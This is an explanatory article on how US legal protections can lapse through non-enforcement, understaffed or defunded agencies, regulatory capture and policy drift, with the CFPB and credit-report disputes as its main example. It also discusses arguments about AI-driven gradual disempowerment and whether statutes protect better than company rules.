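# Legal protections that lapse through non-enforcement and defunded agencies

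## How a protection can lapse while the law stands

A legal protection is a right or duty in law meant to shield people from harm by a stronger party, such as a lender or an employer. Most protections work only because someone checks whether the stronger party obeys and acts when it does not. In the United States, that job often falls to a federal agency. If the agency loses its money, its staff or its will to act, the protection can stop working while the statute remains in force. This problem is old, but it has become more pressing since 2025, when the second Trump administration began to shrink several consumer and civil-rights regulators.

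### A debt that belonged to someone else

The credit report of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, wrongly listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan as hers. Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion (the "credit bureaus"), compile such reports on most American adults and sell them to lenders, landlords and employers. The error lowered Sheppard's credit score by about 85 points and kept her from getting a more accessible home for her disabled father. ProPublica (2026), an investigative news outlet, reported that she spent nearly a year trying to have the loan removed.

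On paper her position was strong. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, now covers disputes in a section headed *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. A credit bureau that receives a dispute must conduct a "reasonable reinvestigation", free of charge, within 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time. Within five business days it must notify the "furnisher", the lender or loan servicer that supplied the entry. It must consider all relevant material from the consumer. It must also correct or delete any entry that is wrong or that it cannot verify, so doubt is supposed to favor the consumer.

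Sheppard disputed the loan with the credit bureaus twice. In June 2025 she complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to write and enforce federal rules on consumer finance. All three companies replied that they had verified the debt as hers, and none addressed her documents. In December she sent a second dispute by certified mail, enclosing a letter in which the loan's own account manager confirmed that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying that it did not believe the letter had come from her. In January 2026 she sued all three. TransUnion settled shortly after the story came out in March, as ProPublica (2026) reported in a follow-up, while Equifax and Experian denied the allegations and continued to contest the suit.

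### Where the chain can break

For Sheppard's right to lead to a remedy, someone had to notice the violation and complain, someone had to investigate, someone had to sue or issue an order, and then the company had to comply. Each of these steps can fail without any change in the law.

Sheppard knew about her loan, but many people learn of an error only when a lender turns them down, and an applicant who loses an apartment may never learn why. Regulators therefore also use supervision, the routine examination of firms without waiting for a complaint or a suspected violation. An examiner can check how a firm's staff handled a sample of disputes. If the examinations stop, violations that victims cannot see go undetected. No other agency can simply step in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy, can sue a credit bureau but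 has no authority to conduct routine supervision.

An agency can also make it harder to complain. The CFPB runs an online portal that forwards complaints to companies, requires a response and publishes data on the outcomes. In February 2026 it added notices to the portal. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, consumers must first dispute an error with the credit bureau, and may not complain until 45 days have passed or while the dispute is pending. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, called the statements that people must now accept "onerous and legally dubious". The CFPB replies that the Act has always sent people to the credit bureaus first, and that credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge bad entries, were using the portal to avoid that step. The Act partly supports the agency, since its duty to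 pass on complaints covers consumers who appear to have already disputed the entry. Sheppard would have met the new requirements, but a less persistent person might read the notices and give up.

Her case failed at the investigation. The section on disputes doesn't define "reasonable", so the word means what regulators and courts make companies do. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million line items, according to ProPublica. That is about 220,000 items per worker, or one every half-minute of a full working year if a person looked at each. (TransUnion says it has since added staff but gives no number.) A credit bureau may also drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, and nobody outside the company reviews that judgment unless a regulator or a court asks. Under the U.S. Code, the furnisher's own duty to investigate, in the form that consumers can enforce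 in court, begins only when the credit bureau passes the dispute along, so a bureau that discards a letter also spares the lender that duty.

Next, somebody must sue or order a correction. Sheppard could sue because the Act contains a private right of action, which lets an injured person go to court without waiting for an agency. For a careless violation, the company owes actual damages plus legal fees (U.S. Code, *Civil liability for negligent noncompliance*). For a willful one, the consumer can claim either actual damages or between $100 and $1,000 (U.S. Code, *Civil liability for willful noncompliance*). The claim expires two years after the consumer discovers the violation or five years after it happens, whichever comes first.

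That right does not extend to a lender's duty not to report a debt that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. Consumers cannot sue over a breach of this duty; only federal and state officials can enforce it. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative enforcement* provisions, a state cannot collect damages for its residents until it has won an injunction and the lender has violated it. The duty is the Act's clearest example of a protection that depends entirely on public enforcers, and it has little force when they do not act.

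Officials have wide latitude to choose which violations to pursue, which lawyers call enforcement discretion. After the change of administration, the CFPB dropped six cases under the Act dating from 2021 to 2024, as the law firm Goodwin noted in *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), but kept one against Experian over its handling of disputes. It had also approved a case against TransUnion in July 2024 but never brought it, ProPublica found.

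The Experian case is evidence against the idea that enforcement simply stopped. The agency filed it in January 2025, days before the inauguration, and its lawyers have kept defending it since. According to the CFPB's page *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, a judge first held that some of the claims were too old, then let the agency plead an agreement that had paused the time limit for suing. The agency had to amend its complaint twice before those claims survived. If a pause in enforcement outlasts the time limit, an agency can lose a claim permanently, as a consumer can. While a federal case is pending, states may not sue the same defendant under the Act over the same alleged violations. A slow federal suit could therefore shield a company better than no federal suit at all, though states can still use their own laws.

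Even after an agency wins a settlement, someone has to monitor compliance. In January 2025 Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and overhaul its dispute process under a legally binding consent order. It had about a year to make many of the changes and must then remain compliant for five more years. The CFPB had a separate agreement with TransUnion to fix the company's failure to place and remove credit freezes promptly, but the agency ended it early after the change of administration.

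Two of the three credit reporting companies reported giving relief less often once enforcement pressure eased. Experian reported relief, usually a change to the credit report, in nearly 20% of CFPB complaints in 2024 and in under 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax, the only one under a new order, showed no similar decline. Companies may be responding to the threat of enforcement, but three companies are a small sample. The number of complaints they closed with non-monetary relief also rose, from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025, according to the CFPB, while credit reporting complaints passed five million. Growth in complaints cannot explain Experian's drop, which would have required about twenty times as many complaints in one year, when the total can have grown only about fourfold. Relabeling might explain it, since the CFPB found that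 companies were using different definitions of "relief". Experian did not answer ProPublica's questions about the decline. CFPB (2023) recorded an earlier drop in relief, from nearly 25% of complaints to under 2% in 2021. Rates recovered after the agency published a critical report and guidance in 2022, which suggests that a regulator's attention matters and that its existence alone is not enough.

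### Non-enforcement and its neighbors

Non-enforcement does not change a law's text or the date its duties begin. Those duties still bind, and new officials can start enforcing them the day they take office, at least for violations that are not yet too old to pursue. Repeal, amendment and delay do change the law or its dates, and they normally involve a public act, such as a vote or a published rule, which opponents can read and often challenge.

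Non-enforcement of a rule can lead to its amendment. In July 2025 three groups sued the CFPB for failing to enforce a 2023 rule requiring small-business lenders to collect data on borrowers' race and gender. The agency meanwhile rewrote the rule, and in May 2026 the two sides agreed to drop the suit, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *CFPB, Consumer Groups Drop Business Lending Suit After Rewrite* (2026). The court never made a final ruling on whether the agency could leave the original rule unenforced.

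An agency may fail to enforce a law because it chooses not to or because it lacks enforcement capacity, which is the staff, money, expertise, data and legal powers needed to find violations and act on them. The US federal government can cut this capacity quickly through a reduction in force, its formal procedure for mass layoffs. *Structural Deregulation*, by the legal scholars Freeman and Jacobs (2021), gave its name to the broader strategy of weakening an agency's ability to carry out its statute without changing the statute, whether by understaffing it or by other means. They exclude ordinary shifts in enforcement priorities, which they expect to swing from one administration to the next. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply from outside, because a dropped case looks the same whether the agency changed its priorities or no longer had the lawyers to pursue it.

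A law can also lose force when the agency enforcing it is left intact. Policy drift is a change in a law's effects that occurs because circumstances change and its text does not. The standard example, used in *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015), is the US minimum wage. Congress did not tie it to inflation, so it loses value whenever prices rise and Congress does nothing. *Drift and conversion* reserves the term for cases where someone deliberately keeps the rule unchanged. In the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the $1,000 cap on damages without proof of loss has eroded in the same way on a small scale, and the complaint system has perhaps eroded more. The CFPB received about 150,000 credit reporting complaints in 2019 and now receives many times more, an increase it attributes partly to credit repair firms and to AI tools that file on people's behalf.

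An agency can go easy on an industry without regulatory capture, which means regulation steered toward the industry's interests and away from the public's. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose capture far too readily and confuse plausibility with proof. Their own definition, which a reviewer in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* finds more precise than most, requires that the industry itself cause the shift by its "intent and action". Some details of the credit bureaus' story suggest capture. The CFPB added its portal notices a week after a letter from the industry's lobbying group, and one of its new senior lawyers used to represent Experian, though she has recused herself from the Experian case. But a president who dislikes an agency for his own reasons could produce the same dropped cases without capture.

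Civil-rights law depends on the same chain, through different agencies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) investigates workers' charges of job discrimination and can sue private employers. The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights investigates discrimination at schools and colleges that take federal money. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division goes to court for the federal government under civil-rights statutes in areas such as voting and housing. Violations are especially hard to notice here, because a rejected applicant rarely sees the other applications. Enforcement therefore relies heavily on disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects, without proof of intent. Finding it usually takes data on a whole workforce or pool of borrowers, which one person seldom has.

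### Why it bears on AI, and three views

Some people now want to use law to guard against a much larger loss. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns of AI disempowerment, the gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that gave people leverage. A company might promise to keep humans in charge of certain decisions, but it can rewrite its policy whenever the promise becomes expensive. A statute is harder to escape, and legislators can entrench it, which means making it hard to repeal or amend. But even an entrenched statute may go unenforced, and a person who loses a job or a loan to an automated system has to get through the same chain that Sheppard did.

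People disagree about how much a written protection is worth when no agency has the capacity to enforce it. One view is that it protects no one, because companies obey when they expect to be caught, so emptying the agency in effect repeals the statute without a vote. A second view is that enforcing less is lawful and often right, since no agency can pursue every violation, enforcement has costs, and voters elect presidents partly to change priorities. A third view is that an unenforced law still has value, because injured people and states may be able to sue under it, cautious firms may follow it anyway, and a later administration can revive it without going back to Congress.

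The three camps disagree partly about facts, namely how far compliance falls when inspections and penalties decline, and whether states and private lawyers can make up the difference. They also disagree about how much of the authority to decide a statute's level of enforcement belongs to the president and how much to the Congress that passed it.

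## The view that a law without enforcers protects no one

People who think that an unenforced law protects no one see the American federal bureaucracy as fragile, whereas its critics often describe it as uncontrollable. In their view, laws that tell an agency to examine banks or keep drinking water safe depend on people to do the work, so a president who makes that work impossible has cancelled the law in practice. Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, wrote of such duties: "These assignments are not suggestions. They are legal mandates." They added that Congress's power to legislate "does not mean much" if a president can keep agencies from functioning.

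The two law professors explain how an agency becomes unable to do its job. Their account is the best support for the view, though they stop short of claiming that a weakened agency protects nobody at all.

### Five ways to disable an agency

Their 2021 article, *Structural Deregulation*, covers five kinds of practice. The most straightforward is leaving jobs unfilled. Between 2016 and 2019, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost 7.6% of its staff by its own count of full-time positions, or 12.2% by the number of people on its payroll. These figures come from *An Embattled Landscape, Part 2b* by EDGI, a network of academics and nonprofit staff that tracks the agency. Ronald Reagan's administration had also understaffed agencies in the 1980s, and in 1989 regulators told the New York Times that the cuts might cost the country billions over the next decade.

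Vacancies at the top can do more damage, because some bodies cannot act without a minimum number of members. From January 2017 until March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from fired federal employees, had too few members to decide cases. In the last year of that gap, a different president was in office and the Senate was slow to confirm his nominees, so a vacancy is not always evidence of a plan to disable the agency.

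An administration can also keep an agency's experts but ignore them, or cut the research they depend on. According to EDGI, EPA research funding fell by 23.4% during the first Trump administration, and funding for chemical safety research fell by 35.6%. An agency that has stopped studying a chemical will struggle to justify a limit on it, even if the statute requires one.

An administration can also withhold money or move offices. Richard Nixon refused to spend funds that Congress had appropriated, a practice called impoundment, and in 1974 Congress passed a law to stop it. In 2019 the first Trump administration began moving the headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees 245 million acres of public land, from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado. Skillen, a scholar at Calvin University, pointed out that the new offices were in a building that also housed oil and gas companies.

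Busywork is harder to recognize. In 2017 and 2018 the State Department assigned experienced diplomats to process public-records requests. Some saw this as punishment, but the department did have a backlog, and it is hard to prove that a necessary task is a pretext.

The last of the five is to disparage the agency in public. Mick Mulvaney called the CFPB a joke while he was a congressman, and in late 2017 he became its acting director. Contempt from an agency's leaders makes it harder to recruit good staff and helps justify the next budget cut.

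### Harder to see, to challenge and to undo

An agency that wants to repeal a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, give its reasons and defend them in court. Freeman and Jacobs call this "substantive" deregulation, and they consider it the lesser danger because opponents can see it coming and a later administration can reverse it. Structural deregulation is "death by a thousand cuts", in which no single vacancy or transfer looks like the end of a legal protection and nobody has to announce their combined effect.

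Opponents also have few legal grounds for a challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, exempts agency management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements. It also lets an agency change its internal organization without asking for public comment, and courts generally treat the president as exempt from the Act. The Constitution obliges the president to execute the laws faithfully, but it isn't clear that a court could enforce this duty. Congress has passed statutes on the civil service, vacancies and impoundment, but *Structural Deregulation* finds workarounds for all of them.

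The EPA's 2025 reorganization shows how little permission an administration needs to close part of an agency. The EPA planned to abolish its Office of Research and Development, which employed more than 1,500 people. According to Scientific American, the plan required general approval from the congressional committees that control spending, but no new legislation, and former officials from administrations of both parties thought Congress was unlikely to block it. The agency also reassigned researchers and told some of them to relocate. In E&E News' *EPA sets 'no surprises' science policy, reassigns researchers*, one employee called this a way to make people resign. The EPA says it does not comment on individual personnel actions, so outsiders have no official explanation to compare with the employee's.

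Rebuilding an agency takes longer than weakening it. The Biden administration moved the Bureau of Land Management's headquarters back to Washington, but by then most of the affected staff had quit or retired rather than move to Colorado. An agency can fill a vacancy in months, but a new hire can't replace twenty years of lost experience. A president who spends a term rebuilding also has less time to govern.

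The events of 2025 support some parts of this account better than others. Freeman and Jacobs had foreseen the firings and the spending freezes, but they admitted that they had not been pessimistic enough, because they had not expected a White House team under Elon Musk to demand access to agencies' computer systems. But the campaign was not stealthy, since its leaders boasted of it on social media, and it was easier to challenge than the two professors had predicted. Within weeks, federal judges had temporarily blocked a freeze on domestic spending and paused an offer to pay civil servants to resign, and the professors conceded that they had perhaps been "too gloomy" about the courts. Their claim that the damage is hard to undo holds up best, since a court order may restore very little once the staff have left.

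Freeman and Jacobs exclude ordinary changes in enforcement priorities from their concept because the next president can reverse them, provided that the agency still has enforcement staff. They also accept that a president may pause pending rules, ask courts to put lawsuits on hold and work with Congress to shrink an agency, but they object to making an agency unable to do its statutory work.

Some writers group non-enforcement with repeals, which they describe as typically transparent and open to review in court. The grouping is odd because a decision to bring fewer cases usually involves no published proposal or comment period. Such a decision is about as hard to see and challenge as a hiring freeze, and differs mainly in being easier to undo. That difference may not matter much to a borrower whose complaint isn't acted on this year.

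### Capture without a hostile president

An agency may also enforce the law weakly under a president who doesn't oppose it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. (Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there.) One of his examples was the quotas on imported oil, which he said cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 a person, too little for most people to organize over, but refiners had a strong reason to organize. Voters can't hold a referendum on every such question, so they elect representatives with wide discretion, and the industry concentrates its efforts on those representatives.

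Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. He predicted looser limits where many farmers owned trucks, where railroads carried freight over long distances (and so faced less competition from trucks), and where the roads were better. All three effects were in the direction he predicted. Together these factors explained half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

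That is decent evidence that interests shape rules, but much weaker evidence that an industry controls its regulator. Carpenter and Moss object that Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Every regulation benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary does not show what the regulation was for. Even a fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket, published by the research center named after Stigler, lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses.

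Stigler was mostly concerned with industries that wanted regulation because it kept competitors out. The view that unenforced laws protect no one depends on the opposite case, in which firms want less regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture": organized firms get a rule or its enforcement made weaker than legislators intended or the public interest requires. They think most talk of capture in recent decades has been about this. Firms may apply pressure through campaign contributions, jobs for former officials or the threat of a lawsuit. The influence may also be cultural, when regulators deal with an industry for so long that they come to see its problems as the industry does.

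To prove capture of any kind, they require the accuser first to give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, and then to show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry, beyond having a motive, deliberately sought the shift and did enough to plausibly cause an appreciable part of it.

The letter that the credit bureaus' lobbying group sent a week before the CFPB added its portal notices is good evidence of action and intent, but poor evidence of cause, because the agency's new leaders may have wanted the notices anyway. Few accusations have even this much evidence behind them. According to a separate article in ProMarket, few systematic studies distinguish industry pressure from other reasons an agency might depart from the legislature's intent.

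Carpenter and Moss's work also counts against the strongest version of the view. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or with a completely new regulator, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. A weakly captured agency therefore still protects people, though less well than it should. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common, and industry influence was far from complete in the agencies that their contributors examined.

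An older worry, though, is that an unenforced law can be worse than none. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator. Olney wrote that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that it satisfied the public's demand for railroad supervision. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted, not what the commission went on to do. Still, his reasoning is sound, because people who believe that a law protects them have less reason to demand effective protection.

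### Drift without anybody's decision

Policy drift can weaken a protection with even less effort, since it requires only that nobody respond when circumstances change. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen take the idea from the political scientist Jacob Hacker and write that drift can occur when neglect opens a gap between a rule and its enforcement. Their example is workplace safety in the United States, where results have varied widely between presidents, depending on how vigorously the federal safety agency enforced the same laws. Freeman and Jacobs would call much of that an ordinary change of priorities. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects any count of how often protections lapse, because Mahoney and Thelen would include cases that Freeman and Jacobs would consider normal politics.

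The EPA's staff has shrunk over several administrations while Congress has added to the laws the agency administers. Since 1985 Congress has passed seven sets of amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act and two to the Clean Water Act, according to E&E News' *Zeldin wants a Reagan era sized EPA. He already has one*. In 2014 it also gave the agency a large water infrastructure loan program. Yet by 2019 the EPA's staff was 21.7% below its 1999 peak and back to a size last seen under Reagan. EDGI attributes between a third and a half of that decline to the years after 2016. The rest came earlier, under presidents of both parties.

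The many powers to block legislation in American law make statutes hard to repeal and drift hard to stop. Committee chairs, either chamber of Congress and the president can all block a change. Mahoney and Thelen argue that this protects a statute's text but does little against drift, because preventing drift requires a majority to act. Opponents who can't repeal a protection may therefore find it easier to let it decay, and making the text harder to repeal wouldn't prevent that.

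The gap between a law's text and its enforcement can also benefit the public. Congress deliberately made the EEOC weak in 1964 to get the Civil Rights Act passed. EEOC officials then worked with civil-rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative-action regimes in the world. This supports the view's main premise, since the people applying the law mattered more than the powers on paper, but it also shows that enforcement that starts weak can become stronger.

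### If the state no longer needs people

All of these accounts assume a government that has some reason to protect its citizens, even if it sometimes fails to. Kulveit and colleagues trace that reason to governments' dependence on their citizens. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and most people have to obey the law voluntarily, because no state can coerce everyone all the time. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. On this account, the need for educated workers and willing soldiers pushed states toward public schooling and wider political rights. "Rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them.

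AI could put many more governments in that position. A state that taxes the profits of automated companies has less need for a productive population, and one with automated surveillance and weapons doesn't need loyal recruits. Elections might continue, but governments would face fewer consequences for ignoring voters or rolling back their civil liberties.

*Gradual Disempowerment* can easily be extended to the budgets of regulatory agencies, though they are not its subject. A government that no longer needed its citizens would have little reason to bother repealing their protections. It could instead leave inspectors' jobs unfilled, and the will to enforce the law could fade while the statute stayed unchanged.

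The people who would most need the statute might also be relying on it more heavily by then. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to make up for lost economic power leaves people more dependent on the state just when it has less reason to serve them. As AI improved, a law requiring human approval of important decisions would also put companies that obeyed it further behind their rivals in speed and cost, giving them more reason to evade it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

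This weakens a common argument for putting AI safeguards in statutes rather than relying on a company's own rules, which is that statutes are harder to reverse. Repealing a federal statute does take both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature. But stopping enforcement takes neither, and may only require an official to decide to spend the agency's time on something else. In that respect, a statute may be nearly as easy to reverse as a company policy.

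Company rules have a practical advantage over statutes because, if training works as intended, a model follows its developer's rules in every conversation without an inspector. But the rules bind only that developer's models, outsiders usually cannot compel the company to keep them, and competitors may never adopt them. A statute can cover the whole industry, including companies that would never have volunteered. Statutes are also harder to repeal than company rules, but they are harder to reverse in practice only while somebody has the means and the will to enforce them.

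Agencies can lose staff and expertise while the statute stays the same, and this is well documented. Whether this leaves the public unprotected depends on how far companies obey without inspections and penalties, which studies of compliance would have to establish. The claim about AI is more speculative. Its historical part, that states grew more responsive because they needed people, draws on a serious literature, but it cannot be tested with controlled experiments, and the oil states are an imperfect comparison. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democracy was firmly established before the oil came. Retired people supply little labor, yet they have defended their public pensions very successfully by voting. The rest of the claim is a forecast, since no government has yet been able to do without its population.

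A government can also neglect people it still needs. In 2025 the United States depended on its citizens for taxes, labor and soldiers, yet its administration began dismantling their consumer regulator. If the will to enforce the law can fade that quickly while the state still needs people, keeping the state dependent on them would not be enough to preserve that will.

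## The view that enforcing less is lawful and often right

The officials who cut back the CFPB say they were correcting an agency that had far exceeded its mandate. In *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought*, Vought (2026) told senators that the CFPB, which he ran as acting director, had imposed huge costs on consumers and pursued a political agenda outside the control of elected officials. The case for lighter enforcement is older than the CFPB, and the agency's admirers can accept much of it.

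### Someone has to choose

Federal law forbids far more than federal officials could punish. In 2010, federal prosecutors charged at most 93 people with possessing marijuana, although possessing any amount was a federal crime. States brought about 750,000 such cases in 2006. These figures come from *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty* (Price, 2014), a law professor's study of how far a president may leave laws unenforced. Congress passes broad prohibitions and then funds only part of their enforcement. The scholars Adam Cox and Cristina Rodríguez call the result a "de facto delegation" of discretion to the executive branch. Discretion also lets officials spare people whom a general law would treat too harshly.

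If someone must choose which laws to enforce, defenders of discretion would rather it be a president, whom voters can remove, than unelected officials. In June 2026, the Supreme Court gave presidents more control over such officials by letting them fire FTC commissioners without cause. Zack Smith of the conservative Heritage Foundation praised the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

In April 2025 the CFPB's new leaders set out their priorities in a memo to staff from the chief legal officer, Paoletta's *2025 Supervision and Enforcement Priorities*. The memo ordered a 50% cut in examinations and similar supervisory work and directed staff to concentrate on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses. Mortgages were the top priority, and the list also included false data that lenders send to credit bureaus, the problem Rebecca Sheppard faced. Student loans, medical debt and digital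 payments were among the areas that would get less attention. The agency reissued the list almost word for word in May 2026 (date from Landrum, 2026, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Update*).

Voters can hold a president responsible for such choices only if they know about them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the CFPB about trends in its supervision. The agency answered many other questions but not those about supervision trends. As a result, the GAO reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 2026), Congress and the public have limited information about the effects of the changes. Price adds that non-enforcement seldom provokes organized opposition, because it benefits some people and penalizes nobody directly. He fears that presidents could use it as a second veto over laws already in force.

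More openness about an agency's priorities would help voters, but it would also weaken deterrence. If an agency keeps its priorities secret, a company has to assume that any violation might bring a lawsuit. Once the agency publishes a list of markets it plans to neglect, companies in those markets know they have less to fear.

### How much enforcement is worth paying for

George Stigler, whose theory of capture supports the opposing view, also made one of the main economic arguments for this one. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) observed that with enough police a country could catch almost every speeding driver, but at enormous expense. A society should therefore aim for the level of compliance it thinks it can afford. An agency reaches the right level when it minimizes the sum of the harm from violations and the cost of enforcement. At that point, another dollar spent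 on enforcement prevents exactly one dollar of harm. Enforcement costs should include those borne by innocent people and firms, which Stigler thought agencies tended to ignore.

He applied the test to counterfeit money. In fiscal 1967, counterfeiting cost the American public about $1.7 million, while the Secret Service spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget on suppressing it. These totals don't show whether the spending was wasteful, because counterfeiting might have been far more common without the agents. To judge that, one would need to know how much the losses would fall if the agency spent a little more.

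A government might try to save money by inspecting less and punishing more. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction gives an expected penalty of $100, and so does a $2,000 fine with a one-in-twenty chance. But Stigler pointed out that if a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. Penalties for small offenses therefore have to stay well below those for large ones, which limits how far a government can raise them.

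By the same arithmetic, an agency can also enforce too little. The CFPB's leaders have given no estimate of the harm the canceled examinations would have prevented, so it isn't clear how they know half is the right number. They also prefer refunds to penalties. Suppose a lender overcharges its customers by $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. If it only has to return the money when caught, it can expect to keep $900,000. Under Stigler's formula, it would have to pay about $10 million when caught to remove the profit, and more to cover the cost of enforcement.

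Refunds do have the advantage of speed. In its *Enforcement Principles*, also from May 2026, the CFPB says that working with companies gets money to consumers without years of litigation. It took this approach with Bilt, which runs a rewards program for renters. An advocacy group, Protect Borrowers, had asked for immediate supervision and, where appropriate, public enforcement. The CFPB instead directed Bilt to ensure full redress, and Bilt offered to reimburse customers for late and overdraft fees connected with a transition in its service (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Adopts New Enforcement Principles*, 2026). Those customers may well have done better than they would have in a lawsuit, but other companies learned that if they make a similar mistake, they will probably only have to refund their customers.

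Stigler's second argument was about democracy. If the public stops regarding speeding as serious, legislators can cut the budget for catching speeders much more easily than they can rewrite the traffic code. "Variation in enforcement provides desirable flexibility in public policy," he concluded. He had in mind a legislature that adjusts enforcement through its spending decisions, so his argument supports Congress cutting an agency's money but not a president doing so alone.

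Both have happened at the CFPB. In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap on how much the agency may draw from the Federal Reserve, from 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses to 6.5% (Law360, 2026). The administration has since proposed laying off 67% of the staff, a figure Congress never voted on. Stigler also noted, in a footnote, that regulated businesses may lobby to limit their regulator's budget. A cut by Congress may therefore reflect the industry's wishes more than the public's.

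### What oversight has cost borrowers

*Does CFPB Oversight Crimp Credit?* (Fuster, Plosser and Vickery, 2018) examines whether the agency's oversight reduces mortgage lending. The CFPB generally does not supervise banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so the paper compares banks above and below that threshold before and after the agency opened in 2011, and again after the 2016 election, when its oversight eased.

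Oversight had little effect on total mortgage lending, but it changed who got the loans. Supervised banks' share of mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which go mainly to lower-income and first-time buyers, fell by 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points, or 10 to 15% of what it had been. These banks also made more large loans to generally affluent borrowers. The shift partly reversed after the 2016 election. But FHA borrowers who were two months behind on a loan from a supervised bank became 16% more likely to avoid falling three months behind. Fuster and his colleagues think the banks had started handling troubled loans more carefully, since oversight didn't change how many borrowers fell behind in the first place.

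So supervision did harm people the agency is supposed to help. The extent of the harm is uncertain, because some borrowers the supervised banks stopped serving may have found loans elsewhere. The study also doesn't cover the CFPB's written rules, which apply to lenders of every size.

Vought used a much larger figure from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, whose *Estimating the Cost of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to Consumers* (2026) estimated that the agency had cost consumers between $237 billion and $369 billion since 2011. The agency says it has returned $21 billion to them. The Council began with a 2013 rule that required lenders to check that borrowers could repay their mortgages. Many loans qualified for a legal safe harbor, but generally not if the borrower's debt payments exceeded 43% of income. Interest rates were 0.16 percentage points higher just above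 that line than just below it. The Council treated the gap as the cost of CFPB oversight and used it to estimate the extra cost of all mortgages. It then extended the estimate to car loans and credit cards based on how many complaints each product drew per dollar lent.

The last step is the weakest. *The Council of Economic Advisers Discredits Itself* (2026), on the law blog Credit Slips, objected that complaints signal unhappy customers, which would suggest too little regulation if anything. The Council also multiplied by 0.7 for car loans, although by its own count they drew 98% as many complaints per dollar as mortgages.

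Credit Slips also argued that borrowers with more debt are riskier and would pay more anyway. That is less convincing, because people just above and just below a cutoff should be almost equally risky. Still, the Council found 38% fewer loans just above the cutoff, so the borrowers who did get them may have been unusual. A more basic problem with using the estimate to defend fewer examinations is that most of it concerns a rule that Congress told the agency to enforce and that still binds lenders without examinations. Lenders might charge a little less, though, if they no longer feared penalties.

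Singleton (2026) supports the cuts but, in *No, Retrenchment at the CFPB Did Not Cost Consumers $26.5 Billion*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it aggravating that the Council had ignored the possible benefits of the agency's work. Singleton mainly disputed Senator Elizabeth Warren's claim that the cutbacks have cost consumers $26.5 billion. More than $20 billion of that comes from abandoned limits on credit card late fees and overdraft fees, but Singleton argued that banks would have made up for the limits by lending less or charging more elsewhere. Another $4 billion comes from dropped enforcement cases. Singleton conceded that consumers suffer if nobody stops fraud, but doubted that all of the cases were sound.

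### Making rules through lawsuits

An agency can sue one company and let the others draw conclusions from the settlement, instead of proposing a rule for public comment. Critics call this "regulation by enforcement". Fuster and his colleagues give an early example from the industry lawyer Alan Kaplinsky. When the CFPB settled its first case, against Capital One, it published a bulletin on how companies should market the products at issue. Kaplinsky saw this as a way to set standards for a whole industry without the usual procedure.

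The complaint has merit, because a company should be able to find out what the law requires before it has to pay for breaking it. The CFPB now promises to bring only cases based on clear authority from Congress or on a rule that has gone through public comment. In the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report, October 2024 to December 2025*, Vought defended dropping nearly twenty lawsuits by saying that the suits had expanded the agency's mandate.

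The Council lists, as proof of overreach, four CFPB rules that Congress nullified and three rules or guidance documents that courts struck down. But most of these were published rules, the kind of policymaking that critics of regulation by enforcement ask for, and Congress and the courts stopped them without anyone having to shut down enforcement. Concern about novel legal theories also can't explain all of the closed investigations. According to the CFPB's *2025 Enforcement lookback*, the agency closed some because they involved lower-priority markets, such as student lending, where a lender can still break a clear rule.

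### Paying twice for the same work

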